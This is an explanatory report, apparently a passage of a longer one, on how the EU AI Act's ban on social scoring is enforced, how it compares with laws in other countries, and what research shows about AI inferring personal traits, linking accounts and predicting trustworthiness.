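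The ban covers a few situations that the GDPR does not. The GDPR binds organisations that process personal data, but a company that sells scoring software for customers to run on their own computers may process none. The ban applies to that company as soon as it puts the software on the market.

The ban also protects people whom discrimination law may not cover. The French claimants rely partly on two EU directives on racial and sex equality. Neither protects people simply for being poor or unemployed, so the claimants have to link the algorithm's effects to sex or ethnic origin. Under the ban, it would be enough that an AI system treated poor people badly without justification.

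Consent may turn out to be the most important difference between the GDPR and the AI Act's ban on social scoring, which has no exception for consent. Suppose a company uses AI to turn people's shopping records into a trust score for landlords, and every tenant explicitly agrees. The GDPR might allow this if tenants had a real choice, but they could object that their consent was not free if no landlord would accept them without a score. FPF considers it unsettled which law prevails when an automated decision meets an exception in Article 22 of the GDPR but falls under one of the AI Act's bans, because the Act "shall not affect" the GDPR. The better reading is that both apply. A GDPR exception lifts only the GDPR's own restriction, so the landlords' score would still be illegal if it met the conditions of the ban.

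## Who enforces the EU ban, and has it been used?

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the EU ban. Since August 2026 they have shared the work with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models and some systems built on them. As of early December 2026, no investigation, court case or fine over social scoring under the AI Act appears to have become public.

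The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules on supervision and enforcement took effect only on 2 August 2025, according to FPF. Nobody could punish a violation during those six months. The AI Office gained its powers over banned practices on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives that day as the start of enforcement, although a national authority that was ready could have acted earlier.

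### From a complaint to a fine

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken it can complain to the national market surveillance authority, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. A resident of the Commission's invented municipality could therefore complain if they lost a housing benefit and suspected that overdue library books were the reason. A rights group could also complain on behalf of people who don't know that anyone has scored them. Authorities must take complaints into account, but Article 85 does not entitle complainants to a decision.

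The authority can monitor a system remotely, demand documents and data sets, order changes and impose penalties. It can also demand source code, but only for high-risk systems, and only if documents and tests have not been enough. A system that decides on benefits is high-risk, so the authority could demand the source code of the municipality's system under those conditions. For a shop's loyalty score, it would have to rely on its more general powers.

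The resident probably cannot say what data the system used. That matters less if the provider and the deployer have to justify the scoring, as they should under paragraph 171 of the Guidelines. The software company would then have to account for the program, and the municipality for its use of library records.

A court may not accept this when a large fine is at stake, because courts usually expect an authority to prove a violation before it punishes anyone. An authority would run less legal risk if it ordered changes based on the municipality's failure to explain itself, but gathered its own evidence before imposing a fine. Paragraph 171 concerns only checks by authorities, so it would not directly help a resident who sued the municipality.

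If the authority finds a violation, it must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most, according to Osborne Clarke's reproduction of the amended Act. If the operator does not comply, the authority must restrict or prohibit the system on the national market. These measures would not restore the resident's benefit, so the resident would have to challenge the municipality's decision separately to get it back.

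If the software company has sold the same program to cities in other countries, the authority informs the Commission and the other member states, and the company has to correct every copy it has supplied in the EU. If the company refuses and the authority restricts the program, the Commission and the other authorities have 30 days to object for banned practices, instead of the usual three months. If nobody objects, the restriction counts as justified and authorities in the other member states must restrict the program too.

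This procedure starts only when a national authority acts. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, reports that researchers are concerned enforcement could be uneven because so much of it is left to national authorities.

Finally, the authority can fine a company up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a banned practice. The maximum for most other violations is 15 million euros or 3%, as Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports.

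The municipality may not have to pay a fine, because each member state decides how far authorities can fine public bodies. This gap is significant because public bodies ran most of the scoring systems that European courts and regulators have examined. The authority could still fine the company that sold the program and order the municipality to stop using it. For a public body, the order may be more useful than a fine because it ends the scoring.

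### Which systems the AI Office supervises

The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, gave the AI Office exclusive power over the providers of two groups of AI systems. The first group contains systems based on a general-purpose AI model from the same company or corporate group, such as a chatbot whose maker also trained the model. The second contains systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* lists Facebook, YouTube, LinkedIn, TikTok and Google Search among these platforms and search engines.

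National authorities keep some systems even when the model and the system come from the same company:

- systems related to products that already have their own EU safety rules;
- systems for critical infrastructure;
- certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions;
- systems for the administration of justice.

These exceptions do not apply to systems on the large platforms.

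The AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group. A single case can therefore have two supervisors:

| Who supplies or uses the scoring | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| A software firm whose program runs on another company's model | National authority |
| The municipality that uses that program | National authority |
| A company whose chatbot runs on its own model | AI Office |
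| A landlord who uses that chatbot to judge applicants | National authority |
| LinkedIn, if it ranks freelancers with AI | AI Office |
| A public body that hires by LinkedIn's ranking | National authority |
| An EU agency such as Frontex | European Data Protection Supervisor |

In the landlord's case, the AI Office could examine what safeguards the chatbot's maker had built in, while the national authority could examine what the landlord asked and how the landlord used the answer. Neither would automatically have all the facts. A national authority that suspects the maker can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

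Whether a national authority or the AI Office enforces the ban depends on who owns the model, not on how dangerous the scoring is. A national authority supervises a start-up that sells tenant screening based on another company's model. If the model's developer bought the start-up, the AI Office would supervise the same product.

People can complain to the AI Office through an online form, which requires their name and contact details, the country where the incident happened and a detailed description. According to PPC Land, the AI Office may pass a complaint to a national authority if the person agrees. Only people with a professional connection to a provider, such as its employees, can report violations anonymously. Anonymous reporting could be important for social scoring because the staff who build a system know what data it uses, while the people it scores usually do not.

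The AI Office can inspect premises, order a company to give it access to a system and explain it, and require the company to keep relevant data. It must send the company its preliminary findings before deciding there was a violation. If the company offers binding commitments and the AI Office accepts them, it closes the case without finding a violation, but it can reopen the case if the company breaks them. A company that refuses to cooperate faces penalty payments of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

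The maximum fine the AI Office can impose for social scoring is less clear. The amended Act refers the Office to the scale national authorities use, which has a 7% maximum for banned practices. But the Act then places violations of "any applicable provision" in the 3% category, and Wilson Sonsini mentions only that lower maximum. The 7% reading is more convincing because, under the 3% reading, the reference to the higher category would have little effect and a model developer could face a lower maximum than a customer that committed the same violation.

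Some of the procedure was still in draft in October 2026. The AI Office normally has five years to act after a violation ends. Under the draft, any of six kinds of investigative step would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

### Do the authorities have enough staff?

Member states had to appoint their authorities by 2 August 2025, and each also needs a single point of contact for the public and other governments. Marcelin reports that in March 2026 the European Commission listed contact points for only eight of the 27 countries. The list still had eight in April, and the appointments in Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain were not yet final. When AI Office enforcement began in August, the Commission was still reminding member states to designate their authorities properly and give them enough resources.

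The list makes the situation look somewhat worse than it is, because Denmark was not on it but has appointed an authority for social scoring. The authority is Denmark's Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen), which also supervises several of the other bans, according to its *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*.

People in Denmark who suspected social scoring could write to an authority, but the rest of the Danish system was incomplete. Denmark's law on the AI Act covered only the banned practices, according to Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reports that a bill to extend supervision lapsed when an election was held in March, so Denmark had no authority for the new transparency rules when they took effect. The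 chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council objected that people who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain.

The AI Office is small for the work it has taken on. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July, days before the Office's new powers began. Politis reports that the Commission was expanding its staff that summer, but the new staff will not necessarily work on social scoring. The Office's new powers also cover the most advanced models and the risk that they will help with cyberattacks or escape human control, which may seem more urgent than an invasive tenant score.

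The AI Office also prefers to begin with persuasion. In its published FAQ, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with model providers "a first tool of choice". If the AI Office handled social scoring the same way, a company could change its product after a few meetings and the public might never hear of it.

### The record so far

FPF wrote in early 2026 that no authority had announced any enforcement or regulatory action on social scoring. The closest thing to a case since then comes from Denmark. In September, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections concerning banned AI practices, in telemarketing among other fields. Telemarketing is a more obvious place to look for manipulation than for social scoring, but the inspections show that at least one national authority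 has begun to check whether organisations obey the bans.

Denmark also has one of the best-known candidates for a first social scoring case, the fraud models used by its benefits authority, Udbetaling Danmark. A parliamentary question published by the European Parliament asked the Commission under what conditions the AI Act would prohibit that system, and included the criticism that the definition of social scoring "remains unclear".

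People may have complained even though there are no public cases. The AI Office treats complaints as confidential, and a national authority may look into one without announcing it. But the AI Office must publish its decisions on violations and commitments, so a completed case against a large provider should eventually become public.

The lack of cases may mean that the ban works. A company that risks a fine of 7% of its worldwide turnover has good reason to drop a doubtful product, and doing so quietly would leave no case on record. Companies may have withdrawn some of the systems that respondents to the Commission's 2024 consultation considered banned, even before the fines took effect.

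Deterrence cannot explain the lack of cases against public systems that operate openly, such as the French family benefits agency's suspicion scores. These systems are not necessarily illegal, but they are prominent enough for an authority to examine. The ban also deters public bodies less in countries where authorities cannot fine them.

The wording of the ban is a better explanation here. A benefits agency can argue that its data are relevant and that an extra check is a proportionate response to a high score. To find a breach, an authority would have to reject at least one of those arguments without any court ruling to guide it.

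Regulators may also prefer to use other laws. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, over sexual images made with X's AI tool Grok (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). That choice is weak evidence about the AI Act's wording, because the AI Office did not yet have its enforcement powers and the ban on such images had not been adopted.

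The lack of reported enforcement is probably due mostly to the law being new and to a shortage of working authorities. National authorities have been able to punish social scoring for 16 months, and many countries had no listed contact point for much of that time. By comparison, a regulator that already existed fined the Dutch tax administration over its fraud list almost four years after the GDPR began to apply.

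If time and staff are the main obstacles, cases should start to appear as the authorities become established, but if the obstacle is the wording, authorities will receive complaints and reject them. National authorities have to report to the Commission every year, and figures on complaints received and rejected would help to show which explanation is right. A complaint about Udbetaling Danmark would be a good test, because Amnesty has already published its accusations and the Danish authority, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, has some experience of the bans. It would have to decide whether another part of the Danish public sector had broken the law.

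## What do other countries and international bodies prohibit?

Outside the EU, few binding laws prohibit social scoring. Texas bans it for public bodies only, and Kazakhstan bans it for everyone unless another law allows it. Brazil's proposed ban is part of a pending bill, and Vietnam's lawmakers dropped theirs before passing their AI law. Most other governments that regulate scoring give people rights to information or review instead of banning it.

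### Texas

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Its ban on social scoring, section 552.053 of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), borrows heavily from the EU ban. It covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, "whether known, inferred, or predicted". It also repeats the EU's two kinds of worse treatment, which are treatment in an unrelated context and treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate.

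The ban also applies if the score leads or may lead to the infringement of any right under the federal or state constitution or under federal or state law. This third alternative has no equivalent in the EU text. A city that marked residents down for criticising the mayor could break this part of the ban even if the penalty was small. The bill that the Texas Legislature first considered included the EU phrase "over a certain period of time", but the final law does not, so a single assessment can count.

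In other respects the Texas ban is much narrower. It binds state and local government bodies, but not public universities or hospital districts. It applies only when these bodies "use or deploy" the system, so a company that sells scoring software to a city does not violate the section. The bodies must also intend to calculate "a social score or similar categorical estimation". The European Commission's hypothetical municipality has that intent, because its system exists to rate residents' trustworthiness. A welfare office with a fraud model would argue that it only intends to find fraud, and a court would have to decide whether a fraud risk score is similar enough to a social score.

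Only the state attorney general can enforce the law. Residents can complain through the attorney general's website but cannot sue under it. If the attorney general finds a violation, the public body can avoid a lawsuit by correcting it, documenting the correction and changing its policies within 60 days. Otherwise, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the body could have corrected, $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not, and up to $40,000 a day for one that continues. The attorney general can also ask a court to order the body to stop. The law presumes that defendants took reasonable care, and it protects those who discover a violation through their own testing.

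Federal action is a limited threat to the Texas scoring ban. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked officials to propose a federal law overriding them. The order excluded state laws on state governments' own purchase and use of AI from that proposal. The scoring ban restricts government use, so it is safer than the parts of the Texas act that bind private developers. An executive order cannot overturn a state law, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

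### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's ban is the broadest as written. Article 17 of the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) prohibits creating or operating AI systems that can assess and classify people over a period of time by their social behaviour or their "known, assumed or predicted personal characteristics". "Assumed" in this unofficial translation seems to correspond to "inferred" in the EU ban. The article binds companies as well as public bodies and applies even if nobody is treated worse as a result, so read literally, it prohibits an ordinary bank's credit model.

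Kazakhstan's ban does not apply "in cases provided for by the laws". A statute on credit bureaus or benefit checks can therefore permit scoring that the ban would otherwise forbid, and parliament could authorise a municipal trust score in the same way. In the EU, a national law would not make a score lawful if it led to disproportionate treatment. The Kazakh ban works more like a requirement that scoring have a legal basis, similar to China's recent limits on social credit penalties.

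Whether the article applies also depends on a system's "functional capabilities", not on how anyone uses it. A general chatbot can assess a person from a collection of posts, so a literal reading would make most chatbots illegal in Kazakhstan. Regulators are unlikely to go that far, but the article has no test for distinguishing a capable assistant from a scoring system.

Kazakhstan's AI law has been in force since 18 January 2026, according to Khamidullina in the legal directory Chambers. Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan Introduces Fines for Misuse of Artificial Intelligence* describes new fines for failing to disclose AI-generated content and for causing harm with AI. Neither offence specifically covers scoring, so the authorities may have to show harm before they can fine anyone for scoring people, even though the law bans scoring whether or not it causes harm. A companion law may be more useful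 to someone with a low score. It prohibits automated processing of personal data that creates, changes or ends a person's rights, with exceptions such as consent, according to the text on the legal website Zakonpravo.kz.

### Vietnam

Vietnam nearly adopted a ban on social scoring that would have covered companies as well as state bodies. The National Assembly's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), a draft AI law dated 10 October, classed social scoring as an unacceptable risk. It would have prohibited state bodies, organisations and companies from using AI to score individuals' social trustworthiness if this led to unfavourable or unfair treatment in unrelated contexts. Unlike the EU's ban, it would not have covered disproportionate treatment in a related context.

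Vietnam dropped its proposed ban on social scoring within weeks. The science minister presented a new draft on 17 November, and the list of banned systems in The Hanoi Times' *Vietnam moves to ban harmful AI systems over safety risks* does not include scoring. Lawmakers passed the law on 10 December. They also reduced the number of risk levels from four to three and removed penalties based on revenue, according to MLex's *Vietnam passes first AI law, removes revenue-based penalties* (2025). The law took effect on 1 March 2026 (VietnamPlus' *AI law takes effect, anchors national governance framework*).

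Article 7 of the final text, the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), prohibits harmful deception, the exploitation of vulnerable groups and dangerous fake content, among other things. The final text also drops the October draft's ban on building large facial recognition databases from illegally scraped images. Lawmakers therefore seem to have generally cut back the bans they had modelled on the EU's, and may not have specifically decided to permit scoring. A scoring system that could seriously damage people's rights can still count as high-risk, in which case the provider must manage its risks and allow for human intervention. The provider does not have to disclose the source code or detailed algorithm, even to the authorities.

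### Brazil

The original text of Brazil's AI bill, *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (Pacheco, 2023), would ban public authorities from "illegitimately or disproportionately" rating or ranking people by social behaviour or personality, through "universal scoring", for access to goods, services and public policies. The news site Brasil de Fato reports that a later version keeps a ban on ranking people by social behaviour, with the same qualification.

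The word "universal" makes the original ban fit the popular image of Chinese social credit as a single score. The ban would probably not cover a fraud score used by one welfare office. The bill instead treats systems for benefits and credit ratings as high-risk.

Pacheco's text would also give people a right to contest decisions based on unreasonable inferences, which could help those scored by private companies. Unreasonable inferences include those that use data unsuitable for the purpose, rely on statistically unreliable methods or ignore the person's individuality. A rejected tenant could use the last of these grounds to challenge a model that lowered their score only because people with similar shopping habits had paid late. No other text compared here deals so directly with inferred characteristics, but the final law may not include this right.

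Brazil may not have a final law for some time. The Federal Senate approved a revised bill on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, in March 2025. In June 2026 the Chamber's president said that deputies were still drafting their text and needed to talk to the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The vote was then postponed until after the October elections (Startupi, 2026, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*), and the bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November (Caldero, 2026, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*). If the deputies change it significantly, the Senate has to vote again, according to Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil's AI Act*.

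### UNESCO and the Council of Europe

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its member states, including China, adopted in November 2021, has the clearest wording of the international texts but no legal force. It states that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes", with no exception for proportionate scores or related contexts. It doesn't define social scoring, so China could support it without conceding anything about its own system, which it presents as a way to enforce laws and contracts. A government could cite the Recommendation to criticise another's scoring, but a person with a low score could not enforce it in court.

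The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted a convention on AI in 2024. The convention binds countries that ratify it but does not name any practice that they must ban. Article 16 requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A country could comply by assessing social scoring and deciding that its existing laws are good enough. The convention covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but gives each party more freedom in how it deals with other private scoring. It takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members.

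### Countries that regulate scoring without banning it

The main US law on private scoring is the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which Congress passed in 1970 to regulate companies that compile reports on people for lenders, employers, insurers and landlords. Its definition of a report includes information on a person's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living". So Congress knew that companies sold judgements of character, and it chose to regulate the trade rather than ban it. Companies may supply reports only for certain purposes. Anyone who rejects an applicant because of a report must tell them, applicants can dispute errors, and companies must leave most negative information out of reports after seven years.

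These rights help against false information but do little against accurate information taken from an unrelated context. The act also largely excludes companies that rely only on their own dealings with a customer. The credit card company that rated customers as worse risks because they had paid for marriage counselling was using its own records.

China's Personal Information Protection Law has regulated automated decisions since November 2021. Article 24 requires organisations to make these decisions transparently and fairly, and bars them from setting unreasonably different prices or terms for different customers. People can demand an explanation of a decision with a major effect on their rights, and can refuse one made solely by automated means. The heaviest penalties fall on companies, which risk fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. Public bodies also have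 duties under the law, but if they neglect them, a higher authority usually orders them to correct the problem. In Texas, by contrast, only public bodies face penalties for social scoring.

The United Kingdom has no ban on social scoring and has loosened its rules on automated decisions since leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Organisations can now make significant decisions without human involvement in many more cases, if they inform people and let them comment, request human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

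South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has no list of banned practices. It requires measures such as risk management and human oversight for "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for screening loan applicants and job candidates. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about 20,000 dollars), and the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. A separate privacy law lets people refuse fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, or ask for an explanation.

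### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who is bound | Must harm or unequal treatment follow? | Inferred traits named? | Penalty | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas ban | Most state and local public bodies | Yes, or be possible | Yes | Up to $200,000 per violation, or $40,000 a day if it continues | Since 1 January 2026 |
| Kazakhstan ban | Everyone, unless a law permits the scoring | No | Yes, as "assumed" | No fine specific to scoring | Since 18 January 2026 |
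| Brazil's bill | Public authorities | The scoring must be illegitimate or disproportionate | No | Up to R$50 million or 2% of revenue proposed | No |
| Vietnam's October 2025 draft | Public bodies and companies | Yes, in an unrelated context | No | None, as lawmakers dropped the ban | No |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Member states, voluntarily | No | No | None | Adopted in 2021, not binding |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | Each state decides what to ban | No | Left to each state | Takes effect after five ratifications |
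| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | Reporting companies, their sources and their customers | No, but a rejection triggers a duty to notify | No | Damages and civil penalties | Yes |
| China's privacy law, Article 24 | Companies and public bodies | For some rights, a major effect | No | Up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover for companies | Since November 2021 |
| UK data protection law | Organisations making automated decisions | A significant effect | No | Up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover | Yes |
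| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Companies that develop or supply AI | No | No | Up to 30 million won | Since 22 January 2026 |

The figures for Brazil come from FairNow's *What is Brazil AI Bill 2338/2023?* A limit based on revenue has little relevance to a ban that binds only public authorities.

### Private scoring

A ban on government scoring leaves out most of the organisations that score people. The EU ban could cover a company that uses AI to turn shopping records into a trust score for landlords, but the Texas scoring ban would not apply to the company or its customers. Texas prohibits the company from intentionally discriminating in unlawful ways, for instance by race or religion, but evidence that its scores disadvantage one group would not be enough to prove intent. A rejected tenant might also have rights under the federal credit reporting law, but these would mainly help if the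 shopping records were wrong.

The Texas act overrides any local rule on the use of AI systems, so cities such as Austin and Houston could not extend the scoring ban to landlords.

Governments can also use scores that private companies produce. The European Commission reads the EU ban as covering scores that public bodies buy. The Texas ban covers an authority that uses or deploys an AI system, and it is unclear whether a city does so when it only receives a list of names and scores. The city could also argue that any intent to calculate a social score was the company's. If a court agreed, public bodies in Texas could buy scores that they are not allowed to produce.

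There is a reasonable case for regulating scoring by the state first. A resident who dislikes one bank can try another, but there is only one benefits office, and no company can take away someone's liberty. The argument is weaker for tenants if every landlord in a city buys the same score. It also doesn't justify exempting private scoring from any limit on the use of unrelated data, since the law could set a more lenient standard instead.

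Neither the Texas ban nor the Kazakh one has yet produced a well-known case. A first case in Texas could end without much publicity, because a public body that corrects its system within 60 days will not face a lawsuit. Regulators have applied the older American law to private scorers many times. In October 2023, for example, TransUnion, one of the three large credit bureaus, agreed to pay $15 million to settle federal charges over its tenant screening reports. The regulators objected that the company had not done enough to keep eviction records accurate, but they did not question whether an old eviction case should count against a tenant.

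## How well can AI systems infer trustworthiness from scattered data?

AI systems are good at inferring facts about people from their writing and are getting better at recognising which accounts belong to the same person. There is much less evidence that these systems can predict how someone will behave. A landlord who asks an agent whether to trust an applicant relies on all three abilities, and a mistake in any of them affects the answer.

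### Inferring facts from text

In an early test, *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) collected 520 public Reddit profiles from forums where people tend to reveal personal details, and labelled eight attributes by hand, such as age, income and place of birth. Nine language models then guessed the attributes from the comments alone. GPT-4, the most accurate, got 85.5% of the labels right on its first guess. Its accuracy was 98% for sex and 86% for location, but only 68% for education and about 63% for income. The income result, which would matter most to a landlord, is based on just 40 examples.

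Writers would hardly notice many of the clues they left. In one illustration, GPT-4 inferred that a commuter was in Melbourne from their complaint about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre used there. Staab and colleagues also ran the comments through a commercial anonymising tool that removed the place names it detected, and GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time. The models cost about a hundredth as much as human readers and took about 1/240 of the time.

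The researchers decided the "correct" answers themselves, without checking them with the Reddit users, and kept only the labels they were fairly sure of. The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers about people whose posts had revealed personal information. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) used more than 500 invented profiles with text and images, so the correct answers were known. The six models it tested were faster and more accurate than people. But invented profiles may contain clearer clues than real ones, and two other AI models graded the answers.

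Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, set a task closer to the landlord's. They gave AI systems the names and main affiliations of 30 consenting computer scientists and had the systems build a profile of each from the web. People then checked every fact. The researchers compared commercial assistants with human experts and with an agent they had built for the task, which ran on several models.

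| System | Facts per person | Share correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with web search | 7.6 | 71% | 13 seconds |
| GPT-4o with search and reasoning | 9.2 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Perplexity with web search | 10.5 | 53% | 15 seconds |
| Qwen3 Coder, deep research mode | 9.8 | 27% | 4 minutes |
| Meta AI, deep research mode | 18.1 | 1% | 7 minutes |
| Purpose-built agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.9 | 93% | 21 minutes |
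| Purpose-built agent using GPT-4.1 | 100.7 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| Human experts | 15.4 | 100% | 18 minutes |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the purpose-built agent found about six times as many facts as the human experts, but around seven of its claims about each person were false. The commercial assistants ranged from useful to worthless, and a user could not have judged a profile's usefulness by its length. Chen and colleagues chose academics as a worst case for privacy because their public records are unusually full, so an agent would have much less to find about an applicant who rarely posts anything.

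When models have little evidence about a person, they tend to infer more than it supports. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tested how 12 models write personalised content for a user they know only a few facts about. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims about the user went further than the facts supported. In a small trial over several rounds of conversation, nine of the models kept adding supposed facts about the user, about 5 to 15 in each round.

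The models also made up details more often when an attribute was harder to observe, which is a bad sign for judgements of trustworthiness, since nobody can observe it directly. A model's success at inferring birthplaces is little reason to believe its judgements of character, because a birthplace is a fact, while calling someone "unreliable" sums up their conduct and depends on which conduct counts.

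### Linking accounts to one person

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts, then had an AI agent with web search try to identify the user. The agent named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

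A landlord would instead start with an applicant's name and look for their pseudonymous accounts. Lermen and colleagues tested this by matching 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When set cautiously enough that 99% of its matches were right, their AI system found 45% of the accounts. An older statistical method, adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1%.

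The system did much worse when people revealed less about themselves. In another test, it had to match Reddit users' posts in a general film forum to their posts in more specialised ones, using only their opinions of films. At the 99% setting, it found 2.8% of the matches. At a looser setting, where 90% of its matches were right, it found 3% of the users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

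These results probably overstate how well the system would do against careful people, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn profile isn't trying to hide, and may have left more clues than someone who is. Still, AI systems are likely to get better at identifying people. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), agents based on GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 tried to find people in a set of 1,000 anonymous Netflix users from incomplete and inaccurate traces of their ratings. The study suggests that success depends partly on how well a model resolves ambiguous matches, not just on how much the data overlap.

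Matching someone to the wrong records may harm them more than a single wrong fact would. It can give an applicant a stranger's whole history, including quarrels and debts, and every later inference would then be about the wrong person.

### Predicting how a life will go

Studies of prediction often report R², which is 1 if every prediction is perfect and 0 if the method does no better than predicting the average for everyone.

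The Fragile Families Challenge was a contest to predict how children and their families in a long-running American study were doing when the children were 15. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) reports that 160 teams used rich data from earlier years to predict six outcomes. The best models were not very accurate, and only slightly better than a simple benchmark. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (Wolfram, 2025) reports that they explained about 20% of the variation in school grades and material hardship, and about 5% in "grit", or perseverance. Of these three, perseverance is probably closest to what people mean by reliability.

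A wider test suggests that those six outcomes were not unusually hard to predict. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15 from data collected between birth and age 9, training up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The median gain in R² over a model that used a single fact was 0.01.

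The most predictable outcomes were mostly physical traits and lasting circumstances, such as height, weight, household income and whether the parents were married. Outcomes about only a parent had a median R² of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for outcomes about only the teenager. Adults may therefore be somewhat more predictable than these figures for teenagers suggest, though 0.11 is still low.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 families from a study of this kind to find out why prediction fails. They concluded that the causes may apply well beyond those families. One limit on prediction is that some of the events that decide an outcome happen after the prediction is made. A tenant who loses a job in March may have both looked and been reliable in January.

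### Do newer methods do better?

Cantrell and colleagues left out the newest AI methods and consider it an open question how well those methods would perform. Two studies partly answer that question.

*LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model on the life histories of about 65,000 people in Germany. From a person's earlier history, the model correctly predicted the type of the next recorded event 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for XGBoost, a standard machine learning method. When the models also had to predict the person's age at the event, the language model was right 35.3% of the time and XGBoost 15.0%. The language model was therefore much better at predicting when an event would happen but only slightly better at predicting its type.

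Some of these predictions are also easy. For example, people who start military service nearly always finish it. All the models did worse for people in their twenties, when a lot changes quickly and many people rent. The models predicted events such as marriages, job changes and diagnoses, so the results do not show whether a model can predict who will keep a promise.

Wolfram's own results are the best evidence against pessimism, because they show that a short text can contain a great deal of information that surveys miss. He used essays of about 250 words that British children wrote in 1969, at age 11, imagining their lives at 25. A system that combined a language model's representation of each essay with other measures of the writing predicted reading ability with an R² of 0.59, slightly better than the children's teachers did. From the same essays, it predicted how much education they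 had completed by age 33 with an R² of 0.26. Adding teachers' assessments and genetic data raised this to 0.38.

The essays were much weaker predictors of motivation and behaviour. The R² was 0.08 for both motivation at school and behaviour problems such as acting out, and 0.03 for problems such as anxiety. Teachers, who had watched the children in class, reached 0.19 for acting out.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius divided trustworthiness into competence and commitment. On this evidence, a model can infer a fair amount about people's competence from their writing, but little about their commitment. A landlord mainly needs to know about commitment, and a model that treats fluent writing as a sign of good character would be assessing competence instead.

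### Judging creditworthiness and honesty

Creditworthiness is the easiest part of trustworthiness to test, because lenders eventually learn who repaid. Researchers often score models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen borrower who repaid above a randomly chosen one who didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025), a standard model trained on loan records scored 0.73, while three small language models without that training scored between 0.61 and 0.67. Combining the best of them with the standard model did not help.

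Today's largest models may do better than those three, but even the specialised model put about a quarter of such pairs in the wrong order. That accuracy can be good enough for a bank, which gains from being right slightly more often across thousands of loans, though it is much less informative about any one applicant.

*Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (2025) describes earlier studies in which even short loan descriptions written by borrowers considerably improved predictions of default. One group of researchers used features such as the length of borrowers' words and the share they misspelt.

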